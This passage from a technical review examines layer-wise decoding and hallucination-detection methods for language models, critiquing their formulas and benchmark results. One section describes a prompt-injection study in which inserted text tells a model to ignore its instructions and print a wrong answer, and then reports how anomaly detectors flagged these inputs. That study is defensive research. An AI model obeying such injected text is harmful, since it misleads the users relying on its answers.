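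But in the overtime example, SLED's estimate already favours the multiplication sign at layer 1, which is unlikely to represent how overtime pay applies. The estimate depends on the last layer's scores as well as the earlier layer's, so the correction may come mainly from an alternative that already scored highly at the last layer. The correction is therefore weak evidence that the earlier layers represented the right step.

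SLED improved MC1 on all six instruction-tuned models in the table, by 0.6 to 3.8 points. Its gains on GSM8K were much smaller, at most 0.3 points for the three Llama 2 chat models. Rashtchian and Juan report improvements of up to 16 percent across newer models, including Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS, and say decoding took only about 4 percent longer than with DoLa. In the original tests, however, SLED took 29 percent longer per token than ordinary decoding for Llama 2 7B and 67 percent longer for Llama 2 70B.

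The method also needs tuning. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) had to update SLED's code to work with newer models and then search for the best settings for each model. Published settings may therefore not work on another model.

### DeLTa: extending the trend

Das, Jin and colleagues (2024) questioned the assumption that the last layer is the most reliable. In *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, they extrapolated the probabilities of important tokens beyond that layer. DeLTa, presented at a workshop in November 2025, uses least squares to fit a straight line to each word's scores at every layer from some middle layer to the last, then extends the line to estimate the score at an imaginary later layer. It then applies the same plausibility cut-off as DoLa.

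Suppose Olympia's scores at layers 30, 31 and 32 are 2, 4 and 4.5, while Seattle's stays at 5. The line fitted to Olympia's scores rises by 1.25 per layer and reaches 6 at an imaginary layer 33. If we ignore all other words, Olympia's probability rises from 0.38 at layer 32, the last layer, to 0.73. Unlike DoLa, which compares only two layers, DeLTa favors words whose scores rise steadily over several layers, and these can include false answers.

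He and colleagues justify the straight line by showing that it fits the scores of likely words better when it starts at a later layer. Near the end of Llama-3.1-8B, the R² is about 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. Part of this improvement is automatic, because a line that starts later has fewer points to fit, and a line always fits two points perfectly.

Their most informative comparison is with a baseline that applies the plausibility cut-off to the model's ordinary output and does not use the middle layers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

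| Model and test | Ordinary decoding | Cut-off alone | DeLTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 39.1 | 44.1 | 44.1 |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 51.3 | 54.5 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 50.0 | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, StrategyQA | 76.9 | 78.1 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 65.3 | 69.7 | 72.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, StrategyQA | 64.0 | 66.0 | 72.1 |

On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which both test factual recall, the cut-off alone did at least as well as DeLTa for all three models. These results are therefore no evidence that DeLTa recovered extra facts from the layers, although the paper says it did for Qwen on TriviaQA. The cut-off never removes the most likely word, so it would make no difference to a model that always picks that word. Its gains suggest that the ordinary decoding picked words partly at random and that the cut-off helped by removing unlikely choices.

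DeLTa beat the cut-off on StrategyQA by 2.8 to 6.1 points, so the trend through the layers may help with reasoning. But it made two of the models much slower. On Llama-3.1-8B, the time per token rose from 30 to 154 milliseconds.

### Skipping layers that reverse the prediction

DoLa, SLED and DeLTa all favour late changes. DeLask, which Li and colleagues published in June 2026, instead treats some late changes as the source of hallucinations. They found that skipping certain layers in the second half of LLaMA3-8B improved its accuracy on TruthfulQA.

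DeLask decodes each layer and records how every word's probability changed from the layer before. It then calculates the cosine similarity between this change and the previous layer's change. The similarity is near 1 when the two layers shifted the prediction in the same direction and near −1 when they shifted it in opposite directions. If it falls below a threshold (−0.15 in the best setting), DeLask blends the layer's hidden state with the previous one. It does this only in the second half of the model, excluding the last layer.

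For example, suppose only Seattle and Olympia have any probability, and Seattle's goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.4 over three layers. The changes are +0.2 and −0.3 for Seattle and the opposite for Olympia, so their cosine similarity is −1. DeLask would weaken the third layer, even though its reversal corrects an error by moving the prediction from Seattle to Olympia.

In principle, DeLask weakens a layer more when the reversal is sharper. The share of the new hidden state that it keeps is

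share kept = 1 / (1 + e^(−βc))

where c is the cosine similarity. But at the best setting, β = 0.01, the share can only vary between 49.75 and 50 percent for a negative c. The method therefore halves the update of every layer it flags, regardless of the size of the reversal.

With this setting, LLaMA3-8B's MC1 rose from 39.72 to 41.74 and its MC2 from 57.10 to 58.76. Seven other benchmark scores rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points. However, lowering β to 0.001, which changes the blend by less than a quarter of a percentage point, reduced MC2 to 56.62, below ordinary decoding. That drop is larger than the reported gain, so the gain may be mostly noise. The best settings also came from the same benchmark used to report the improvement, which tends to exaggerate it.

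### Why better answers need not come with better uncertainty scores

Accuracy depends on which word a decoding rule picks for each question, but an uncertainty score has to rank answers across questions, so a rule can improve accuracy while making the ranking worse. For example, ordinary decoding might get three of five questions right and be less confident in both errors than in any correct answer. A contrast rule might correct one error but make the model more confident in the other than in any correct answer. Accuracy would rise from 60 to 80 percent, while the AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.

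DoLa's formula makes this kind of problem likely because it measures how much a word's probability has grown, not how high it is. Suppose the model settles on an answer before the first candidate layer, and both layers in the contrast give Canberra 0.88 and Sydney 0.10. The ratio between the layers is 1 for both words, so each gets a probability of 0.50. Canberra, the model's confident and correct answer, would then look more doubtful than Olympia, which the contrast raises from 0.40 in the last layer to 0.90.

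The cut-off also distorts DoLa's probabilities. If both layers gave Canberra 0.92 and Sydney 0.08, Sydney would fall just below the cut-off of 0.092, and DoLa would give Canberra a probability of 1. So a difference of 4 percentage points in the model's probability for Canberra can change DoLa's from 0.50 to 1.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested how well the altered probabilities rank answers by quality. The prediction-rejection ratio they used compares the benefit of withholding the least certain answers with the benefit of withholding the worst ones. A higher ratio is better, and a negative ratio means that worse answers tended to look more certain. When the confidence score was the probability of the whole answer, DoLa ranked TriviaQA answers worse than ordinary decoding did on all six models for which the paper lists exact ratios. The ratio fell from 67.6 to 64.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct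 and from 71.4 to 65.0 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

Most of these drops are small, but they are consistent. DoLa also made the models look more certain. On TriviaQA, the average entropy per token fell from 0.13 to 0.05 for Llama 2 7B Chat, while its answer quality barely changed (11.4 to 11.6 out of 100).

SLED produced larger changes on programming problems. Llama 2 7B Chat solved 47.0 percent of them, up from 34.8 percent, but the ratio fell from −11.0 to −41.2. This evidence is less reliable because SLED's average uncertainty scores were negative. They were supposed to be negative log-probabilities, which can't be below zero, so the software may have used adjusted scores that weren't proper probabilities.

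A system can avoid the problem by choosing words with a contrast method but taking its confidence from the original final probabilities, which the same forward pass already provides. In the Olympia example, it would answer "Olympia" with a confidence of 0.40 instead of 0.90. Some researchers use DoLa's score directly to detect errors, but the fact that decoding with DoLa improves accuracy is no evidence that the score will work for this.

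## Building an error detector from the path through the layers

Contrast methods change which word the model picks, whereas an error detector gives the answer an uncertainty score without changing it. In a 32-layer model with vectors of 4,096 entries, the hidden-state path contains 131,072 numbers for every token, far more than are needed to compute a score. Anyone building a detector therefore has to decide what to record at each layer and how to summarise it. They also have to decide whether to train the detector on answers already marked right or wrong. This training usually helps on similar questions but may not help on others.

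### Probabilities decoded at every layer

One option is to use a lens to decode the probability of each possible answer at every layer, and record these probabilities. Belrose and colleagues did this with the tuned lens to detect prompt injections, which are messages slipped into a prompt to override its instructions. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions from nine tasks, with and without a message telling it to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

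For each question, they put the log-probabilities of all the options at all the layers into one list. With four options and 36 layers, the list has 144 numbers. They then used two standard algorithms to measure how unusual the list was. An isolation forest splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate one list from the rest. Unusual lists need fewer splits. The local outlier factor checks whether a list lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours do. They trained both algorithms only on normal prompts, with no examples of the attack.

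The baseline used only the middle layer, measuring how far its hidden state was from those of normal prompts, allowing for how much the entries normally vary. The table gives the AUROC of each detector on five of the tasks, and the effect of the attack on Pythia's accuracy.

| Task | Isolation forest | Local outlier factor | Single-layer baseline | Accuracy, normal → injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
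| BoolQ | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| SciQ | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |

The tuned lens and the baseline both had near-perfect results on three more tasks. On the last task, MC TACO, the tuned lens reached at most 0.74 and the baseline reached 1.00. The path therefore beat the single layer on only one of the nine tasks, ARC-Challenge. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, since the baseline uses many entries from one layer and the lens uses a few numbers from every layer.

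This detector identifies unusual prompts, so it can miss the many wrong answers that come from ordinary ones. If a model learned from bad data that Sydney is Australia's capital, its trajectory on a question about the capital could look completely normal.

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) scores the answer itself from decoded predictions. It measures how surprising the answer is at each layer, with and without the question in the prompt, and adds up the differences. Suppose a middle layer gives "Canberra" a probability of 1/4 with the question and 1/64 without it. The surprise (the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability) is 2 bits with the question and 6 bits without, so the layer contributes 4 bits. If the next layer gives 1/2 and 1/64, it contributes 5 bits, for a total of 9.

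The method decodes with the model's own unembedding, which can favour certain words in early layers. That bias affects both measurements, so subtracting one from the other should remove part of it. A harder problem is that the question also makes "Sydney" much more likely than it would be without context, so a plausible wrong answer could score almost as high as the right one.

### The length and angle of the path

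A detector can also skip decoding and measure the geometry of the hidden states. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, first average the hidden states of all the answer's tokens at each layer. This gives one vector per layer, from h(0), the average word embedding, to h(L) at the last layer. They then measure the length of each step between layers and the angle between the vectors before and after it:

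M(ℓ) = ‖h(ℓ+1) − h(ℓ)‖

A(ℓ) = arccos( h(ℓ+1) · h(ℓ) / (‖h(ℓ+1)‖ ‖h(ℓ)‖) )

Each length is divided by the direct distance from h(0) to h(L), and each angle by the direct angle between them. The first of the two scores, CoE-R, is the average relative length minus the average relative angle. A higher score means the answer is more likely to be correct.

Here are two invented answers from a three-layer model whose vectors have only two entries.

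| | h(0) | h(1) | h(2) | h(3) | Step lengths | Step angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | (3, 0) | (3, 4) | (0, 8) | (0, 4) | 4, 5, 4 | 53°, 37°, 0° |
| Answer B | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | (3, 4) | (0, 4) | 5, 3, 3 | 90°, 37°, 37° |

Both paths start and end at the same points, which are 5 units and 90 degrees apart. Answer A's steps total 13 units, so the average relative length is 13/(3 × 5), or 0.87. Its angles add up to 90 degrees, which gives an average relative angle of 0.33 and a CoE-R of 0.53. Answer B's path is shorter and turns back on itself, with an average relative length of 0.73, an average relative angle of 0.61 and a CoE-R of 0.13. The detector would rate answer A as more likely to be correct.

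The formula gives higher scores to long paths and small angles because Wang and colleagues saw this pattern in the correct answers of Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They compare the longer path to slow, deliberate thinking in people, but their measurements don't test that comparison.

Their second score, CoE-C, treats each step as an arrow on a flat plane, with length M and direction A. The score is the length of the average arrow, which is 4.04 for answer A and 3.28 for answer B. Adding 10 degrees to every angle would rotate all the arrows together and leave the score unchanged. CoE-C therefore penalises angles that differ from step to step, and large angles only indirectly, whereas Wang and colleagues argue that it falls as the angles grow, like the first score.

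They tested both scores on seven models that had 7 to 72 billion parameters and reasoned step by step before answering. The table shows the average AUROC over the models, with the entropy of the final output as the baseline.

| Type of question | Output entropy | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
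| Reading (Belebele) | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The gains are consistent, although outside mathematics the baseline was only slightly better than guessing. The scores are also quick to compute. For Llama-3-8B, computing one took about a millisecond, compared with 12.6 seconds to generate the answer.

It is less clear which feature of the path matters. On Llama-3-8B, the angles alone came within 1 point of CoE-R on all four types of question, and the lengths alone came within 1.6 points of CoE-C. The two scores seem to measure largely different things on that model, so these results only weakly support combining length and angle.

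Wang and colleagues describe their method as label-free because it involves no training. But they chose to treat long paths and small angles as signs of a right answer after comparing right and wrong answers on four of the datasets they later tested on. That choice doesn't suit every model. For Qwen1.5-7B on mathematics, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.38, so wrong answers tended to get better scores than right ones. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC to 0.62, but a user would need some labelled answers to know that the sign was wrong.

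### Spread, drift and convergence

Averaging over all the tokens gives "the" as much influence on the path as "Canberra". *D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead averages only the tokens that the answer's last token attends to most. Its drift score is the average distance the resulting vector moves from one layer to the next. It also computes a dispersion score, the average distance of the answer's tokens from their centre within each layer. It then rescales both scores to the same range and takes their mean. A higher value again suggests a correct answer.

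D2HScore beat both CoE scores in most settings across five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On Belebele with Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.77 for CoE-R and 0.57 for the highest softmax probability. However, a simple "energy" score, which sums up the size of the final logits before the softmax normalises them, reached 0.78 on the same questions. On MMLU, the energy score did slightly better than D2HScore (0.700 to 0.697).

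Dispersion is measured at each layer separately, so it doesn't follow the path. Yet for Llama-3.1-8B on Belebele, it scored 0.77 by itself, close to 0.79 for drift and 0.81 for the two together. Drift was clearly better on Llama 2, while dispersion was slightly better on a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model.

That last model also produced the highest result, an AUROC of 0.98 on Belebele, where the softmax probability already scored 0.92. The result may be this high partly because Ding and colleagues cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, and reasoning models often write more than that. An answer cut off before its conclusion would presumably count as wrong, and a detector could flag it as unfinished without detecting any factual error.

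*Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) measures how a token's hidden state approaches its final value. The method calculates s(ℓ), the cosine similarity between the state after layer ℓ and the state after the last layer. It then finds the layer τ, from the tenth onwards, where the smoothed curve of s(ℓ) bends most sharply. The stability score is 1 minus the variance of the similarities up to τ, and the convergence score is their average rise per layer after τ. The method weights the two scores equally and combines the results across tokens using attention weights.

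The convergence score uses less of the path than it appears to. An average rise depends only on the first and last values, and the last layer's similarity to itself is always 1. The formula therefore reduces to

convergence = (1 − s(τ)) / (L − τ)

If τ is layer 24 of 32 and the similarity there is 0.6, the score is 0.4/8, or 0.05. The score would be the same whether the state moved steadily towards its final value or wandered on the way.

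On six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.84 across four question-answering datasets. It was highest for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on Natural Questions, where the best sampling-based method reached 0.77. But the individual parts of the score often detected errors poorly. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, stability scored 0.51 and convergence 0.47, both about chance level, while the combination scored 0.77. Two such scores can produce a useful one if their errors cancel, but the paper doesn't show that this happens, so the result needs confirmation.

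### What labelled answers add

Wang and colleagues compared their CoE-R and CoE-C scores with two detectors trained on labelled errors, ITI and MIND, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On TruthfulQA, the source of ITI's training data, ITI had an AUROC of 0.83, while CoE-R had 0.72 and CoE-C had 0.75. On three sets of maths and science problems, ITI's AUROC fell to between 0.46 and 0.48, MIND's was between 0.44 and 0.51, and those of the CoE scores were between 0.60 and 0.75.

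The maths problems were a hard test for ITI and MIND, because both had learned only from factual errors. Still, the comparison shows the risk of training on labels. A classifier that takes thousands of entries as input can learn which topics the model gets wrong in the training set, which doesn't help on other topics. One argument for recording the path is that a short summary of it holds less information about the topic. A detector trained on that summary might keep the benefit of labels and lose less accuracy on new questions.

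### Reading the updates instead of the states

Another option is to record only the update that each layer adds to the residual stream. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds a detector from these updates by checking, at each layer, whether the update to a token points towards the tokens that token attends to.

The calculation starts with the update Δx = x(ℓ) − x(ℓ−1), where x is the token's hidden state. The next step is to average the layer's attention scores over its heads, the parallel copies of the attention step, to see how much the token attends to every token in the context. The update is then projected onto the hidden state x_j of each of those tokens:

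p(j) = Δx · x_j / ‖x_j‖

A softmax turns these projections into a distribution. The ICR score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between this distribution and the attention distribution, computed over the tokens that receive the most attention.

Suppose the context has three tokens, "capital", "Australia" and "is", and the projections onto them are 0, 2.08 and 0. The softmax of these projections is 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the attention weights are also 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the ICR score is 0 bits. If the layer mostly attends to "capital", with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 0.45 bits.

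Zhang and colleagues take a low score to mean that the update comes mainly from attention, and a high score to mean that it comes mainly from the feed-forward step, where they expect stored knowledge to enter. This interpretation is plausible but indirect, because attention multiplies each token's state by a learned matrix before adding it to the stream. Even an update that comes entirely from attention can therefore point away from the states it draws on.

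They average the scores over the answer's tokens, which leaves one number per layer, and train a network with fewer than 16,000 parameters to predict whether the answer is a hallucination. The table shows its average AUROC across four datasets (HaluEval, SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA). Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's tokens were, and SAPLMA is a network of about 110,000 parameters that reads hidden states from a single layer.

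| Model | Perplexity | SAPLMA | ICR Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The ICR Probe had the best score in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. SAPLMA won the other two, on TriviaQA with Qwen (0.82 to 0.77) and with Llama (0.77 to 0.73). A trained detector that reads one layer therefore gets most of the same advantage over perplexity, and using the path through the layers adds between 1 and 4 points on average.

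In further tests on Gemma, Zhang and colleagues replaced the attention scores with equal weights, and the AUROC fell by only 3 to 6 points, to between 0.77 and 0.80. With equal weights, the score depends only on how concentrated the projections are. So most of the signal seems to come from whether an update points towards a few tokens or many, and much less from whether the layer attends to those tokens.

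Removing the middle third of the layers lowered the AUROC the most on three datasets. On HotpotQA, it fell from 0.84 to 0.74. On HaluEval, removing the last third lowered it more. The middle layers also matter for detectors that don't follow the path through the layers. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) trained detectors on one layer at a time and found that the most reliable layers were between half and three quarters of the way through. In Mistral-7B, the best was layer 17 of 32.

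The ICR Probe works poorly on single tokens. In a wrong answer of "18.5 hectares", it gave "hectares" a 4 percent chance of being correct but the digit 8 a 99 percent chance. It also tended to rate full stops and words such as "The" as reliable in wrong answers. Selecting the answer's key tokens before averaging would probably help.

When the training and test questions came from different datasets, the ICR Probe's AUROC fell by 8.6 percent on average, compared with 10.2 percent for SAPLMA. This supports the idea that a summary of the path transfers better, but the difference is small.

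A related design adds up only the feed-forward updates, layer by layer, to form a separate path. Eleven features describe the shape of this path, and none of them changes if every update doubles in size. The straight-line distance between a path's ends divided by its total length, for example, would also stay the same. In the three-layer example, this ratio is 5/13 for answer A and 5/11 for answer B. A sparse linear probe computes the uncertainty score as a weighted sum of the features, with many of the weights set to zero.

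This probe was better than the softmax probability at choosing which answers to withhold. The area under the risk-coverage curve improved by up to 21 points, with the largest gains where the softmax probability was worst calibrated. For instance, a gain of 21 points would lower the average error rate across all levels of coverage from 40 to 19 percent. Unlike the softmax probability, the probe is trained on labelled answers, so this comparison alone can't show how much of the gain comes from the path and how much from the training.

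The probe's main advantage over a large network is that people can interpret its weights. Each feature has a simple geometric meaning, so the weights indicate where in the model errors tend to arise. At some layers, for example, the representation settles on a direction too early, and at others the update opposes the sum of the earlier updates.

*HalluTracer* (2026) places a truthfulness probe at every layer and tracks how the probe output changes from one layer to the next. It measures the change caused by the hidden state moving separately from the change caused by switching to the next layer's probe. This matters because probes trained on different layers can give different outputs even if the model has added nothing relevant in between. Five of HalluTracer's thirteen features are averages and fluctuations of these two changes, mostly over the middle layers.

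### Comparing every pair of layers

The detectors above mostly compare neighbouring layers, or each layer with the last. *Between the Layers Lies the Truth* (Badash, Belinkov and Freiman, 2026) compares every layer with every other. It applies a softmax directly to the entries of each hidden state, without the unembedding, and calculates the KL divergence between the resulting distributions. These distributions are over the vector's entries, not over words.

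If the vectors have two entries and the state is (2, 0) at one layer and (0, 2) at another, the softmax gives (0.88, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.88), and the divergence between them is 2.2 bits. Comparing every pair of layers in a 32-layer model gives a map of 32 × 32 = 1,024 divergences for each token. A set of decision trees learns from labelled answers to predict from this map whether an answer is correct. The softmax exaggerates large vector entries, so a few unusually large ones could dominate the map. Dividing the entries by a temperature first can reduce this effect.

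Badash and colleagues tested the maps on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with questions on trivia, films, mathematics and other subjects. They compared the maps with a linear probe that reads the hidden state directly, using two measures. The area under the precision-recall curve measures ranking, as AUROC does. The Brier score here is 1 minus the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. If the detector gives a correct answer a probability of 0.8, the squared gap is 0.04 and the score is 0.96. The table shows the maps' advantage over the probe in percentage points.

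| Model | Ranking, same dataset | Ranking, new dataset | Brier, same dataset | Brier, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.80 | +2.86 | +4.88 | +21.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | −1.37 | +0.95 | +1.52 | +4.35 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.72 | +1.35 | +3.38 | +4.28 |

The maps ranked answers slightly worse than the probe on the dataset they had learned from, and slightly better on others. We would expect this if compressing the path removes details about the topic. The improvement in the Brier score was larger, especially for Llama, so the probe seems to become badly overconfident or underconfident on new datasets. The maps can beat the probe on a new dataset and still do poorly there.

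The third test shows why that matters. Badash and colleagues trained both detectors on Qwen3-14B at full precision and tested them on a compressed version that stores each weight in 4 bits. The average Brier score was 0.37 for the maps and 0.32 for the probe, both worse than the 0.25 a detector would get by giving every answer a probability of 50 percent. The maps still ranked answers fairly well, with an average of 0.82 to the probe's 0.80, but both detectors' probabilities need recalibrating before they are used on a compressed model.

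Badash and colleagues left simple output scores such as entropy out of the main comparison because they consider these scores brittle on new kinds of data. So the main results don't show how much the maps add beyond the final probability. The researchers acknowledge that the maps cannot separate epistemic uncertainty from the uncertainty of a question with several acceptable answers. The informative pairs of layers also differed between models, which suggests that each model needs its own detector.

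### Learning how the states move

All these summaries depend on someone choosing the features. *HD-NDEs* (2025) has a network learn them, using neural differential equations. In the simplest form, a network f estimates how fast a state z is changing, and a solver moves the state forward in small steps:

z(t+1) = z(t) + f(t, z(t))

This has the same form as a layer adding its update to the residual stream, but in HD-NDEs, t generally counts tokens instead of layers. The method takes each token's hidden state from one layer, usually the last, compresses it, and follows the sequence from the first token of a statement to its end. A classifier then labels the statement true or false. Because the method tracks changes from token to token, its results are not evidence about the path through the layers.

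HD-NDEs follows the tokens because many probes read only the last one. If a true and a false sentence differ only in an early word, their final hidden states can be almost identical. HD-NDEs has three versions. In the first, the starting state determines the whole path. In the second, each new token can change the path. The third adds random noise.

Six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters processed true and false statements about companies and scientific facts. The best of the three versions had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80, while the best baseline for each model and topic had 0.59 to 0.71. Choosing the best version after seeing the results exaggerates the gain somewhat, although the best version was always either the second or the third.

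The statements may have made the task easier. GPT-4o wrote opposites of existing statements with as few changes as possible, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". If many of the false statements contained an added negation, a detector that reads every token could partly learn to spot words like "doesn't". The models being tested also didn't write these statements, so detecting that one is false is a different task from detecting that a model has made a mistake.

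More complex detectors don't necessarily perform better. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a neural-ODE probe had an average AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.952 for a regularised logistic regression.

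## Checking whether the detector reads the path or something simpler

A detector trained on the path through the layers can score well without using the path. The hidden states also reflect the wording of the answer, the topic of the question and the model's final confidence, and a classifier will use any of these that separates right answers from wrong ones in its training data. Five comparisons help identify the source of a high score.

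| Comparison | How to run it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Train a classifier on the words of the question and answer | The path detector does no better |
| Final probability | Train a classifier on the softmax probabilities of the answer's tokens | The path detector does no better |
| Best single layer | Train a probe on each layer and pick one using the training data | The path detector does no better |
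| Same layers, no differences | Give the probe the hidden states instead of the changes between them | The path detector does no better |
| New dataset | Test on questions from a source the detector has not seen | The AUROC falls to about 0.5 |

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) ran versions of all five. It compared 22 detection methods on six datasets using Llama-3.3-70B, then tested a few of them on eleven more models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

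One of the 22 is their own path detector, DRIFT. It averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens at 60, 70, 80 and 85 percent of the model's depth, then subtracts every pair of averages. A logistic regression takes as input the six differences, their lengths and the cosine similarity of each pair, which comes to 49,164 numbers for Llama-3.3-70B. Their version of another path detector, HalluShift, uses only the cosine distance between the states at 60 and 85 percent depth. Their version of SAPLMA is a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state at one layer.

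The table gives the AUROC of eight of the scores they computed for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Score | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Classifier on token probabilities | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
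| DoLa's score | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| HalluShift | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Concatenated hidden states | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

### The wording of the answer

The prompts for the first four datasets contain prepared answers, so the model reads right and wrong answers instead of writing its own. If the two kinds differ in style, a detector can tell them apart by style alone. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested for this with a baseline that uses TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives rare words more weight. The baseline has no access to the model, yet it reached 0.98 on HaluEval, so DRIFT's 0.96 there is no evidence that it detects anything beyond wording. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT beat the baseline by only 0.04, less than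 the 0.05 margin the researchers require.

Their formula leaves it unclear what the baseline does, though. As printed, it is

score = cos(tfidf(wrong answer), tfidf(reference answer))

This gives the right and wrong answers to a question the same score, so it can't rank one above the other. If the code instead compares each answer with the reference answer, the baseline uses information that a detector in use would not have. The 0.98 also doesn't prove that any particular probe used the wording, since SAPLMA got only 0.54 on HaluEval.

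A rerun in which the model generated its own answers to the HaluEval questions gives more direct evidence. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 on the prepared answers to 0.62. Some of the drop may have another cause, because a model's own mistakes could be subtler than prepared ones. But 0.62 is the more relevant number for monitoring a model as it writes.

A fairer text baseline learns from the same labels as the probe. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used one on responses that had not yet stated an answer after 48 tokens. A probe on the hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a TF-IDF classifier trained on the prompt and the same 48 tokens. The 95 percent interval for the gap is wide, from 0.032 to 0.206, because only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong. A fine-tuned language model predicted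 better from the text than TF-IDF did. The hidden states did not beat every text-based method at ranking answers across different questions, but they still helped to tell apart two answers to the same question.

Comparing answers to the same question also stops a probe from scoring well just by recognising topics the model gets wrong. Seo, Lee and Yeo found that existing detectors rely heavily on such shortcuts, which do not carry over to other domains (*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, 2025).

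Another risk with long responses is that the text may state the answer or the model's confidence before the point where the probe reads it. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models' reasoning about future events. The probes were much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. They cut each text off before the final answer, and also tracked the responses whose reasoning had not already revealed the answer. For one model, that left 423 usable responses from a test set of 2,960.

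### The final probability

On HaluBench, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.56, far below the 0.91 of DRIFT and SAPLMA. But this compares trained detectors with an untrained score. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a logistic regression on simple statistics of the token probabilities, such as their mean, minimum and slope over the answer, and this baseline reached 0.76. Training the baseline on labels therefore closed more than half of the gap, and the hidden states accounted for the remaining 0.15.

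*Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested seven models and found that confidence scores from the output outperformed probes on the hidden states in every model with more than 410 million parameters. The probes' advantage was that they could flag a question before the model had written anything.

The original tests of HalluShift also had mixed results. *HalluShift* (Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues, 2025) compared the detector on HaluEval with an earlier method that uses only token probabilities. HalluShift was more accurate on dialogue (88 versus 66 percent), less accurate on question answering (92 versus 95 percent), and almost level on summaries (99 versus 98 percent). Shifts between layers therefore seem to have helped on one of the three tasks, although differences in wording could also have affected these results.

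DoLa's score never exceeded 0.62 in the tests on Llama-3.3-70B. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* reports that it averaged 0.58 across three smaller models and three datasets. Two separate evaluations found DoLa to be a weak detector, regardless of how it affects word choice.

The cleanest way to make this comparison is to add hidden states to a classifier that already uses token probabilities, as Liang and colleagues did on TriviaQA. The gains from adding hidden states were much smaller than the gaps that papers on path detectors usually report, though the classifier also used sampled answers.

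### One layer or several

To test whether the differences between layers matter, Hussain and Kantarcioglu gave a probe the hidden states themselves, joined into one long list. The table shows the average AUROC over their twelve models.

| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT (differences between layers) | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| SAPLMA (one layer) | 0.706 | 0.879 |
| Concatenated hidden states | 0.718 | 0.883 |

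On TruthfulQA, concatenation beat DRIFT for all twelve models, and SAPLMA beat DRIFT for eleven. On HaluBench, concatenation beat DRIFT for eight models and tied with it for one.

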